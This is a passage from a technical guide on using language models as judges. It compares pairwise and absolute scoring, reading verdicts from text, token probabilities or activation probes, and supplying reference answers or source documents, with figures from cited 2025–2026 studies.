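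Yagubyan argues that comparison "amplifies" differences that may not exist, because the judges picked winners even though the average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The statistical test behind this claim found no significant difference between the two sets of answers across all tasks. But the two answers to a given task could still have differed in quality, since one model could have been better on some tasks and worse on others. Given the noise Yagubyan reports, a gap of about 0.23 points between two averages of 50 scores would be detectable on a typical task, so some of the gaps were probably real.

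Absolute scores were also noisy, with a margin of error of 1.2 points for a single score. That is several times the average gap, so scoring each answer once would often have ranked the two in the wrong order. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show whether the comparisons exaggerated differences or detected ones that were lost in the noise of the scores.

The choice of statistic can also decide which form looks better. A common version of Kendall's τ, τ-b, adjusts for ties. Gondara and colleagues describe three answers whose true order is a, b, c, and a pass/fail judge that passes a and b. The judge gets a τ-b of 0.82, but anyone using it to find the best answer would have to choose between a and b at random. On real data, pass/fail scoring ranked first among five formats under τ-b for two of three judges. Under τ-a, which gives tied pairs no credit, it ranked last for two of the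 three. A builder comparing scoring forms for selection should use a measure that counts a tie as a random choice.

### Good rankings with unreliable grades

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges tended to overrate how relevant passages were to search queries. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters labelled passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and dataset, 45% to 67% of labels were above the human label, and 5% to 12% were below it. Most of the non-relevant passages that the judges overrated received a 1 or 2.

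The same models then compared passages that people had placed in different quality classes, with each pair shown in both orders. The verdict changed with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs, and the researchers counted these as ties. When the two verdicts agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. The judges chose the worse passage in both orders for only 4% to 10% of pairs. Comparison was fairly accurate when it produced a clear result, but it often did not. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was not relevant at all, nearly a third of the pairs ended in a tie.

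In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, graded answers to 14 kinds of visual task from 1 to 5. The researchers used conformal prediction to turn each grade into an interval that should contain the human score 90% of the time. This method sets the interval's width from the models' errors on examples with known human scores.

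Of the 14 tasks, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on questions about charts, at 0.51. But the average interval for those questions was 3.08 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. A builder could learn something from the scores about which answers were better, but almost nothing about whether a particular answer deserved a 2 or a 4. Even the ranking was far from perfect, and the study did not test pairwise scoring, so it does not show that comparing answers would have worked better.

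All three judges scored bad answers too high and excellent ones too low. They gave answers that a person had graded 1 between 0.9 and 2.0 points too many, and answers graded 5 between 0.7 and 1.0 too few. Part of this pattern may come from the human grades. Each answer had only one human grade, and some of the lowest grades will have been unusually harsh and some of the highest unusually generous.

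Absolute scores were much more precise on a dataset of image captions, where several people had rated each caption. With the same judge and method, the average interval was 0.68 points wide, and the correlation with human scores was 0.91. The captions formed a single, well-defined task and had less noisy labels, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. It does show that absolute scoring does not always produce wide intervals.

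### Choosing a form for the candidates

When candidates differ greatly in quality, absolute scoring is usually the better choice. Both forms can separate a good answer from a clearly bad one, but scoring each answer once takes fewer calls and avoids position bias. The builder should first check that the judge gives different scores to different answers, because the counterspeech judges that gave every reply a 1 would have failed however different the replies were.

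Comparison works better for close candidates with a similar style, such as one model's answers before and after a small change to its prompt. Their absolute scores will often tie, while comparing them in both orders may reveal a small but consistent preference. That preference is more trustworthy over many prompts than on a single one, where the verdict may change if the judge runs again. A builder choosing one answer from several should still test both forms, because Landesberg found that scoring did better in small tests with four candidates.

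Comparing candidates is riskier when they differ in style. Answers from two companies' models, for example, often vary in tone, length and formatting as well as in quality. For such candidates, absolute scoring on a narrow criterion is the safer starting point, especially if the criterion can be checked. A builder who wants to use comparisons can first have another model rewrite a sample of the losing answers in the winner's style, and rewrite the same answers neutrally as a control. If the style change flips many more verdicts than the neutral rewrite, the judge is responding to style.

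The hardest pairs to judge are close in quality but different in style. Absolute scores may tie, and relative comparisons may depend on tone rather than quality. A second judge with the same preference does not solve this, so the builder needs human labels for some of these pairs. If people can't agree on the better answer, reporting a tie is more accurate than forcing the judge to choose.

Inflated grades matter most when absolute scores have to meet a threshold. Accepting every passage that the relevance judges graded 2 or above would have included many that people had graded lower. If the interval around a typical score includes both passing and failing scores, the judge should not decide alone. A more specific rubric or reference answers may narrow the interval, and people can review the cases that remain uncertain.

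The choice of scoring form may matter less when the verdicts are only an intermediate step. Gondara and colleagues used one judge's verdicts in five formats to select training data, then fine-tuned small models on the selections. The formats often chose different examples, and most beat random selection when half the data was kept. But no format's models beat another's according to more than one of the four judges in the final evaluation. The test could have missed small differences, but its results don't justify the expense of pairwise comparisons at that stage.

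## Reading the verdict: text, token probabilities or internal activations

The printed verdict is only a small part of what a judge computes. A builder can read the verdict at three levels. The text is the printed grade and any explanation, and every model provides it. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to output each grade, but only some providers return them. Activations are the intermediate values that the model's layers compute to predict the next token, and builders usually have to run the model themselves to read them.

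Authors define black-box and white-box access differently. Al Masoud and colleagues count logits as white-box access, so token probabilities fall in the same category as activations. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, count only activations as white-box. They count token probabilities as black-box because a commercial API (the interface through which a program calls a hosted model) can return them without exposing the model's internals. A method labeled "black-box" may therefore still be unusable with a provider that returns only text.

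### Turning probabilities into a score

Providers usually give token probabilities as natural logarithms, or logprobs. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, explains that a value closer to 0 means higher confidence. A probability of 0.98 has a logprob of −0.02, and a probability of 0.60 has one of −0.51. The builder turns the logprobs back into probabilities and averages the grades:

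expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Here s is a grade and p(s) is the probability the judge gives it. Two answers with the same printed grade can have quite different expected scores:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.4 |

For answer A, the probability-weighted average is 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 = 3.6. Under deterministic decoding, a builder who reads only the text sees a tie at 4, even though the weighted average is below 4 for A and above 4 for B.

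*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) credits this method to G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had noticed that printed grades clustered on a few whole numbers, which weakened the judge's rank correlation with human ratings.

In practice the calculation needs some care. The model may put part of its probability on tokens that aren't grades, such as "The", so the builder has to divide by the total for the permitted grades. Gulati and Wunder do this for a judge that answers YES or NO, after adding up the different tokens that express each verdict:

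p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / [P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens)]

An API may also return only the few most probable tokens. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 9, and the five tokens returned have a total probability of 0.97. If the other 0.03 belongs to unlisted grades, it could shift the expected score by up to 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 points. On a 0–100 scale, a grade may take more than one token, in which case the probabilities at a single token position don't give the full distribution over grades.

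An expected score also hides how the probability is spread across the scores. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both produce 3.0. The second case is worth human review, so it helps to store the spread as well as the average.

### How much the expected score helps

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely one. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each judge had to identify which of two answers people preferred, on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. A right choice earned 1 point, a tie half a point and a wrong choice nothing.

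The expected score, or its pairwise equivalent, was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The cases combine the four judges with three prompt forms and five sets of questions, with and without reasoning, so they are not independent. Some of the largest gains came when small judges named the better of two answers without scoring either. On MT-Bench, with reasoning, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.5%. The figures below are for answers scored separately on RewardBench, from 1 to 9, without reasoning.

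| Judge | Accuracy, most likely score | Accuracy, expected score | Pairs tied on the most likely score | Expected score's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement from using GPT-4o's expected score instead of its most likely score comes from ties. On the 17% of pairs where the most likely scores tied, accuracy rose from 50% to 72%, which accounts for about 3.7 points of the 4.0-point overall gain. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. When GPT-4o scored both answers in one prompt, using the expected score raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.6%.

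A finer scale was not a substitute for reading the token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues widened the scale to 99 points, the tie rate for GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, but its accuracy stayed at 72%. This fits the finding by Gondara and colleagues that judges leave most of a fine scale unused.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the expected score, which subtracts a penalty for the chance of a low grade:

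penalty = √(average of [max(expected score − s, 0)]²)

The expected score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. An answer certain to get a 4 has no penalty. An answer with equal chances of a 3 and a 5 also has an expected score of 4, but its penalty is √(0.5 × 1²), or 0.71. Subtracting that gives a cautious score of 3.29. The improvement on RewardBench was small, at 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

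Token probabilities can also settle some pairwise comparisons that position bias would otherwise turn into ties. Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 0.90 when X comes first, and gives Y a probability of 0.60 when Y comes first. The printed verdicts disagree, so the usual rule records a tie. But the average probability for X is (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, which favours X. With Llama 3.1 8B and prompts that allowed a tie, averaging the two distributions before picking the most likely verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

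The choice of reading mattered less for ranking whole lists. GPT-4o was about equally accurate with either reading, although the probabilities gave a better measure of how uncertain each preference was.

### Reasoning before the verdict narrows the distribution

Builders often ask the judge for a short explanation before the grade, partly because a person can check the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that this made the grade's probabilities less informative. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from about 0.8 points on a 1–9 scale without reasoning to 0.3 with it.

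This is probably because the explanation commits the judge to one line of argument. Once the model has written that an answer contains a serious error, a low grade becomes nearly certain. Any uncertainty about whether it was an error affected the wording of the explanation, and no longer shows in the probabilities of the grade.

Judges that scored answers were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the verdict was the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. When Llama scored RewardBench answers separately, removing reasoning raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with this method. Accuracy rose less with the most likely score, from 69.6% to 72.2%, because that method doesn't use the extra spread in the probabilities that appears without reasoning.

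The effect reversed when small judges had to name the better of two answers without scoring either. On MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing, when it had to answer without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that small judges need the reasoning to use two answers at once. Much of the loss disappeared when the judges scored each answer in the pair.

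The study used only one reasoning prompt for each form of judging, and the explanations were brief. Its judges also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models trained to reason at length may gain more from reasoning than they lose from a narrower distribution, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### Which models return token probabilities

The providers of many of the strongest models now return only text, so the verdict has to be read from that. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, allows a request to include logprobs (the log probabilities of tokens) only when the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two cannot return logprobs.

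A builder who wants token probabilities from a GPT-6 model therefore has to use one of these three and switch its reasoning off. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that switching reasoning off may not make scoring much worse. The limited choice of models may be a bigger drawback, since GPT-6 Luna matched voters' rankings worst of the judges in Han and Kim's test.

Claude models have never returned logprobs, according to Hsiao. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for programs written for OpenAI's models, confirms that this interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty. The request doesn't produce an error, so a program can run normally without receiving any probabilities.

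The withdrawal of logprobs is less well documented for Google's Gemini. Hsiao dates it to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text but to 3.0 Pro in the supplement. Posts on Google's developer forum may explain the discrepancy. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that preview versions of both models returned logprobs on Google's cloud platform until both stopped on the same day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault and was told in a reply that it was intended for all 3.X models.

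The posts disagree about whether the older Gemini 2.5 models still return logprobs. J_Kvt found that 2.5 Flash did, while a user in the other thread said that 2.5 had stopped returning them too. Google's newer Interactions API may not help either, since a developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* found no setting for them.

| Models | Token probabilities | Basis |
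|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Official guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Official guide |
| Claude | No | Official page for the compatibility interface; Hsiao |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Forum reply; Hsiao |
| Gemini 2.5 | Uncertain | Conflicting user reports |
| Open-weight models on the builder's own machine | Yes, for every token | Direct access to the model |

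Other settings can also interfere with logprobs. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of logprobs came back empty whenever the request also required a fixed data format for the output, as many judging programs do. The number of tokens returned has also varied. Hsiao gives a maximum of 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes successfully requesting 20 from GPT-5.4. Before designing a judge around logprobs, a builder should send one request with the exact model and settings to check that the response includes them.

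### Estimating the distribution by repeated sampling

With text alone, a builder can estimate the expected score by running the judge several times with random sampling and averaging the printed grades. The error shrinks slowly:

standard error = standard deviation of the grades / √(number of runs)

Answer A above gets a 3 in 40% of runs and a 4 in the rest, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.49. The standard error of the mean score is 0.15 after 10 runs and 0.05 after 100. One call with logprobs would have given the mean of 3.6 directly.

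Judging each answer ten times also costs ten times as much. In the earlier example of ten systems and 500 prompts, pointwise scoring would need 50,000 calls instead of 5,000, and 35 million input tokens instead of 3.5 million. Comparing every pair of systems in both orders would take slightly fewer calls.

The provider's interface affects the price of sampling a verdict several times. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one output per request, so each sample needs its own call. Prompt caching would make the repeated input cheaper, but the compatibility interface doesn't support it, although Anthropic's own software libraries do.

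When the judge reasons before giving its verdict, averaging repeated samples captures uncertainty that logprobs after a single explanation miss, because each run can follow a different line of argument. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether it improves accuracy.

Some repeated grading may be necessary anyway. Through Anthropic's compatibility interface, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) below 1. According to OpenAI's guide, temperature cannot be set at all while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. Builders cannot use deterministic decoding with these models, so a single printed grade is one draw from a distribution they cannot see.

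### Asking the judge for its confidence

A cheaper text-only method is to ask the judge for a confidence figure along with its verdict. Earlier researchers advised against this because models tended to give figures that were too high and repeat a few round numbers. Hsiao argues that this advice is out of date for leading proprietary models, given the right prompt.

The basic version of the prompt asks whether the candidate meets a criterion, and requests True or False with a confidence from 0 to 100. It also explains what the figures mean. For example, 95 to 100 is for cases with no room for another reading, and 45 to 54 is for mixed evidence. Hsiao's recipe adds two things, a warning about overconfidence and a short debate that the judge conducts with itself. A condensed version for summaries might read:

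```
Does the summary cover the article's important content?

The judge first writes the case for "true" and the case for "false", each with quotations, then weighs the two in an explanation and decides.

Your past judgments have been overconfident. Look for
reasons you may be wrong before you give a high figure.

Answer: True or False
Confidence in that answer: 0 to 100
```

The confidence refers to the chosen answer, so True at 80 means a probability of 0.80 that the summary meets the criterion, and False at 80 means a probability of 0.20. This gives a graded score from a single call, but the judge must first write two arguments and a conclusion. An expected score without reasoning needs only one output token.

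Hsiao tested ten leading proprietary models, three smaller proprietary models and five open-weight models, though no single experiment used all 18. The ten leading models checked 2,700 claims from nine tasks in the AggreFact collection against source documents. The table gives the average change from the basic prompt, in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of claims that were supported. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

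| Addition to the basic prompt | Calibration error, older models | Calibration error, newer models | Balanced accuracy, older models | Balanced accuracy, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −4.5 | −3.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Debate only | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Both | −4.5 | −3.1 | −1.8 | +0.7 |

Hsiao calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older group includes GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025. The dividing line falls in the second half of 2025.

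The warning produced almost all of the improvement in calibration. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the debate to the warning increased the calibration error by about two points, so a builder who mainly needs calibrated probabilities from those models could leave the debate out. The debate kept the scores spread out, whereas ordinary reasoning made them bunch together, much as Wang and colleagues had found with token probabilities. Hsiao's explanation is that a judge reasoning freely builds a case for one side, while the debate makes it consider both before deciding.

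The second part of the full warning tells the judge that it is especially overconfident when it answers False, which could make it more lenient. Balanced accuracy did not fall on the newer models, but a builder whose judge already passes too many answers should test the prompt without that part.

### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Hsiao compared stated confidence with G-Eval on SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 17 machine-written summaries each. Experts had rated the summaries for three qualities, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 for consistency with the article, 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance. Hsiao treats the qualities with less agreement as more subjective, and considers a judge more robust if its rank correlation with the experts falls less steeply as subjectivity increases.

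G-Eval was more robust than stated confidence on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less robust on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A flat slope doesn't by itself show that a judge is good, because a judge that matched the experts equally badly on all three qualities would also have one. But the average correlation with the experts rose steadily with each GPT generation when using stated confidence, while G-Eval's went up and down.

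This part of the evidence covers only four GPT models, because GPT was the only one of the three proprietary families that still returned logprobs on recent models. The slope for each model rests on only three qualities. The two methods also used different prompts, one asking for a rating and the other for a True or False verdict. For the two models where G-Eval fell behind, the API returned five tokens instead of 20, so G-Eval may have lost part of the distribution. Hsiao does not test whether the prompts or the missing tokens explain the results.

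There is better support for the claim that the recipe improves on the basic confidence prompt. The recipe made 16 models more robust on SummEval and nine models more robust on HelpSteer2, a separate dataset of rated chatbot answers. The improvement on HelpSteer2 was small, with the slope falling from 0.280 to 0.258.

All of Hsiao's tests were pointwise. For comparisons, the best evidence is Landesberg's test, in which stated confidence was closer to the real win rate than token probabilities were. The two studies agree, but neither included the GPT-6 models. Stated confidence may contain information that the verdict's token probabilities lack. As evidence for this, Hsiao cites *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a study of open-weight models.

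### Reading the judge's activations

A model's activations contain more information than its text or its token probabilities, because the model compresses the activations into the next token. But activations are unlabelled, so the usual way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples which activation patterns go with right and wrong answers.

Gulati and Wunder built such a probe for mathematics problems, using three open models that each judged their own solutions:

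1. The model solves a problem, then receives a second prompt asking whether the solution is correct.
2. The researchers record p(YES), the judge's normalised probability of a YES.
3. They run the same judging prompt again and record the output of every attention head at the final position. Attention heads are the parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens, and these models have hundreds of them or more.
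4. On training problems with known answers, they find the 32 heads whose outputs best separate correct solutions from wrong ones.
5. A small neural network learns to predict correctness from those 32 heads. The final score averages five such networks, each with a different random start.

They then asked which score would better guide a reviewer who can check only 5% of the solutions. Each method flagged the 5% it scored lowest. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The third column gives the best possible result, 5% divided by the share of wrong solutions.

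| Model and problems | Wrong solutions | Most errors a 5% review can find | Errors found with p(YES) | Errors found with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
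| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. The largest gain was for Gemma on GSM8K, where 66 reviews caught about 39 of the 80 wrong solutions instead of 21. The gains on MATH were small partly because there was little room for improvement. With Llama, almost every solution the probe flagged was wrong, so a better score could hardly have caught more errors in the same number of reviews.

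The share of errors among the solutions that nobody reviews follows from the same figures:

remaining error rate = share of wrong solutions × (1 − share of errors found) / (1 − share reviewed)

For Llama on GSM8K, this is 0.178 × (1 − 0.120) / 0.95 = 16.5% with p(YES) and 14.5% with the probe, so users would still see many wrong answers with either method.

The probe's advantage depends on what share of solutions the reviewer can check. With 20% under review, the probe no longer had a clear lead for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K. AUROC, a common summary statistic, can hide such differences. It is the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one, and Gulati and Wunder prove that it depends on the share of errors found, averaged over every possible review size. For Qwen on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.858 with the probe and 0.873 with p(YES), yet when 5% of solutions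 were reviewed, the share of errors found was 9.3 percentage points higher with the probe.

Gulati and Wunder also used the scores to choose which 10% of GSM8K problems should get five new attempts and a majority vote. For Llama, whose own verdicts were poor, the probe raised accuracy by 1.22 points more than p(YES) did. For Gemma, the two scores gave the same accuracy. Even when an answer is probably wrong, another attempt may not fix it.

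### Why a probe may not transfer

A probe trained on one set of problems worked less well on the other. In all six tests, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target problems. The judge's own p(YES), which needs no training, did better than the transferred probe in five of the six. The two sets of runs also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum length of the solutions, so the type of problem may not be the only cause.

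Training a probe requires thousands of answers with known correctness, from the same model and the same kind of task, so the comparison with p(YES) is somewhat unfair. A classifier trained on the same labels, but using only p(YES) and visible features of the text, might have come closer to the probe's performance. Gulati and Wunder trained a simple detector on seven surface features, such as the solution's length and its number of arithmetic symbols. When used to select GSM8K problems for extra attempts, it beat random selection by 1.21 points for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma, compared with 2.20 and 0.89 for the probe.

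It is also unclear whether the probe detects that a solution is correct or that the judge believes it is correct. The two usually coincide, so the training labels cannot separate them. If the probe detects the judge's belief, it will share the judge's confident mistakes. Testing this would require many cases in which the judge is wrong, and the study did not analyse such cases separately.

Other researchers have applied probes beyond mathematics. Gulati and Wunder cite *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), which looks for factual errors in long answers. Both uses depend on labels of right and wrong. The results on mathematics don't show whether a probe could improve judgments of clarity or tone, where even people disagree on the labels.

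### Choosing what to read

The judge's written grade is often enough for an average over many prompts, once the team has calibrated it on human labels. Token probabilities and internal activations matter more when the team has to choose between similar answers or decide which ones a person should check.

For those tasks, a builder whose judge returns logprobs can start with the expected score, without having the judge reason first, since this uses one output token and needs no training. If the API returns only text, the builder can instead use stated confidence with the overconfidence warning, adding repeated sampling for the few cases where the extra calls are affordable. A probe makes sense mainly for a stable, high-volume task with checkable answers, where the builder runs an open-weight judge and already has thousands of labels.

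A labelled sample of a few hundred prompts can show which text or probability reading works best, because the judge can produce all of them for the same candidates. For selection, the team should compare the captured gain, and for review, the share of all errors found when it checks as many answers as it can. It has to repeat the comparison when the judge model changes. Within the GPT family, for example, the more robust reading on SummEval switched from token probabilities to stated confidence in about a year.

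## Relying on the judge's own knowledge or supplying it

A judge that cannot answer a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Its token probabilities and activations are of limited help, because the judge can be confident and wrong. The builder can instead put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as a reference answer, a source document, search results or the output of a tool.

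### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had six models answer 200 questions, 40 on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench and 160 on business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the models then acted as judges, trying to pick the right answer from pairs in which one was right and one was wrong. The table gives their agreement with the analysts (kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

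| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

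A human-written reference answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 65% to about 92% on questions it could not answer itself, and from 89% to 96% on questions it could. References that the judges wrote themselves helped only on questions they could already answer. Accuracy here is (1 + κ) / 2, which assumes that the right answer came first in half of the pairs.

The analysts could see the human references when they marked the answers, which may have brought their verdicts closer to those of a judge given the same references. But references written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked nearly as well as human ones, so a reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it.

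### What each kind of knowledge adds

The token figures below extend the earlier example of ten systems and 500 prompts, where pointwise scoring took 5,000 calls and 3.5 million input tokens. The lengths are assumptions.

| Supplied knowledge | Added to each prompt | Extra input tokens | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | One correct answer, 400 tokens | 2 million | A person writes or checks each one |
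| Source document | The text the answer should follow, 4,000 tokens | 20 million | Finding the right passages, if the system has not stored them |
| Web search | Five short results, 500 tokens in total | 2.5 million | Search fees and waiting time |
| Tool output | Test results or error messages, 100 tokens | 0.5 million | Extra calls to write code, and a safe place to run it |
| Worked examples | Five graded answers, 3,000 tokens in total | 15 million | Choosing and grading the examples |

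Tool output can come from running code or from static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it. Worked examples mainly show the judge the boundaries between grades. For instance, the grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. It also supplies the right answer to the question being graded, which examples from other questions can't provide.

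### Writing and checking reference answers

When MT-Bench introduced reference-guided grading in 2023, GPT-4 wrote the references, and they improved agreement with people. But Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected many correct answers. Unrelated references did not have this effect, perhaps because a judge can more easily see that they don't belong. Nearly every system, including the strongest, fails questions whose references are wrong, so people doing an audit should first recheck the references for questions that nearly every system fails.

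Good references take a long time to write. Each finance question and its reference took about an hour, so 500 would take about 500 hours. That is six minutes for each of the 5,000 verdicts in the example, and the time per verdict falls whenever the team reuses the set. Having a model draft the references and a person check them should take less time. The drafts should come from a different model than the judge, because using its own references made a judge more likely to pass its own wrong answers.

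### Reference solutions and partial credit

A reference works best when the judge only has to compare two final answers, because grading a chain of reasoning is harder. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams, each with a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. It repeated the test on 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models imitating students.

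| Grader | Exact score, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | not tested |

The human graders agreed closely, so an ambiguous marking scheme cannot explain most of the judges' errors. The researchers also extracted more faulty passages from the model-written solutions (328) than from the students' (278), which suggests that the model-written ones were not easier to grade just because they had fewer mistakes. Students' steps were less predictable to a language model, and Mao and colleagues suggest that judges are less used to such reasoning. Rewriting the style of the answers did not close the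 gap.

In the 64 cases where Gemini was off by at least two points, it most often misjudged how serious an error was (26 cases). It often gave partial credit for work after a calculation mistake when the marking scheme allowed none. In another 20 cases it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Every judge in the main test had the reference and the marking scheme, so the results don't show how much these helped. A team grading human work should validate its judge on human work, because model-written test answers would have made three of the four judges look much better.

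### Source documents, and when a reference gets in the way

Many tasks have no single right answer but have a source that the answer must follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not give the cost. In three runs, a judge that saw only the reply found no fault. With the passages in the prompt, the same judge pointed to one that gave a cost range per square foot.

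On claims from the LLM-AggreFact collection, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it was less accurate without the document than the cheapest was with it.

On news summaries, a reference summary was a poor substitute for the article. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only a correct reference summary, compared with 0.565 with neither reference nor article. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that were justified, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. This is probably because two good summaries include different details, so the judge treats a true detail as an error if the reference leaves it out. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

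To find this fault, an auditor can have people grade a sample of rejected answers using the source but not the reference. If the graders pass many of these answers, and the judge's explanations cite differences from the reference, the reference is too narrow. Listing several acceptable answers may be enough for short questions, but summaries are better judged against the source.

The judge rarely needs all of the source. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, supplying only the most relevant 11% kept 98% of the full text's recall (the share of real errors found). In the cost example, this would cut the extra input from 20 million tokens to about 2.2 million. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing it with a plausible but wrong document did more damage, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4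 to 20.9.

An auditor can look for this by reading the passage behind each complaint the judge makes about answers that people consider error-free. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint makes this check easier. It also reduced false complaints slightly, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Missing material does more harm when the generator revises its answer on the judge's advice. In a test on following instructions, a judge that had not seen the instructions criticised the answers, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after revision. Just telling the generator to revise raised the share to 87%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed constraints did nearly as much damage. A judge could lack those constraints in a product whose rules are in a hidden system prompt.

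### Searching only when the judge is unsure

For live questions, a team usually has neither a reference nor a chosen source. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let the judge use a web search, but only when it needs one:

1. The judge marks the answer true or false from its own knowledge, and the system computes an uncertainty score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the verdict stands.
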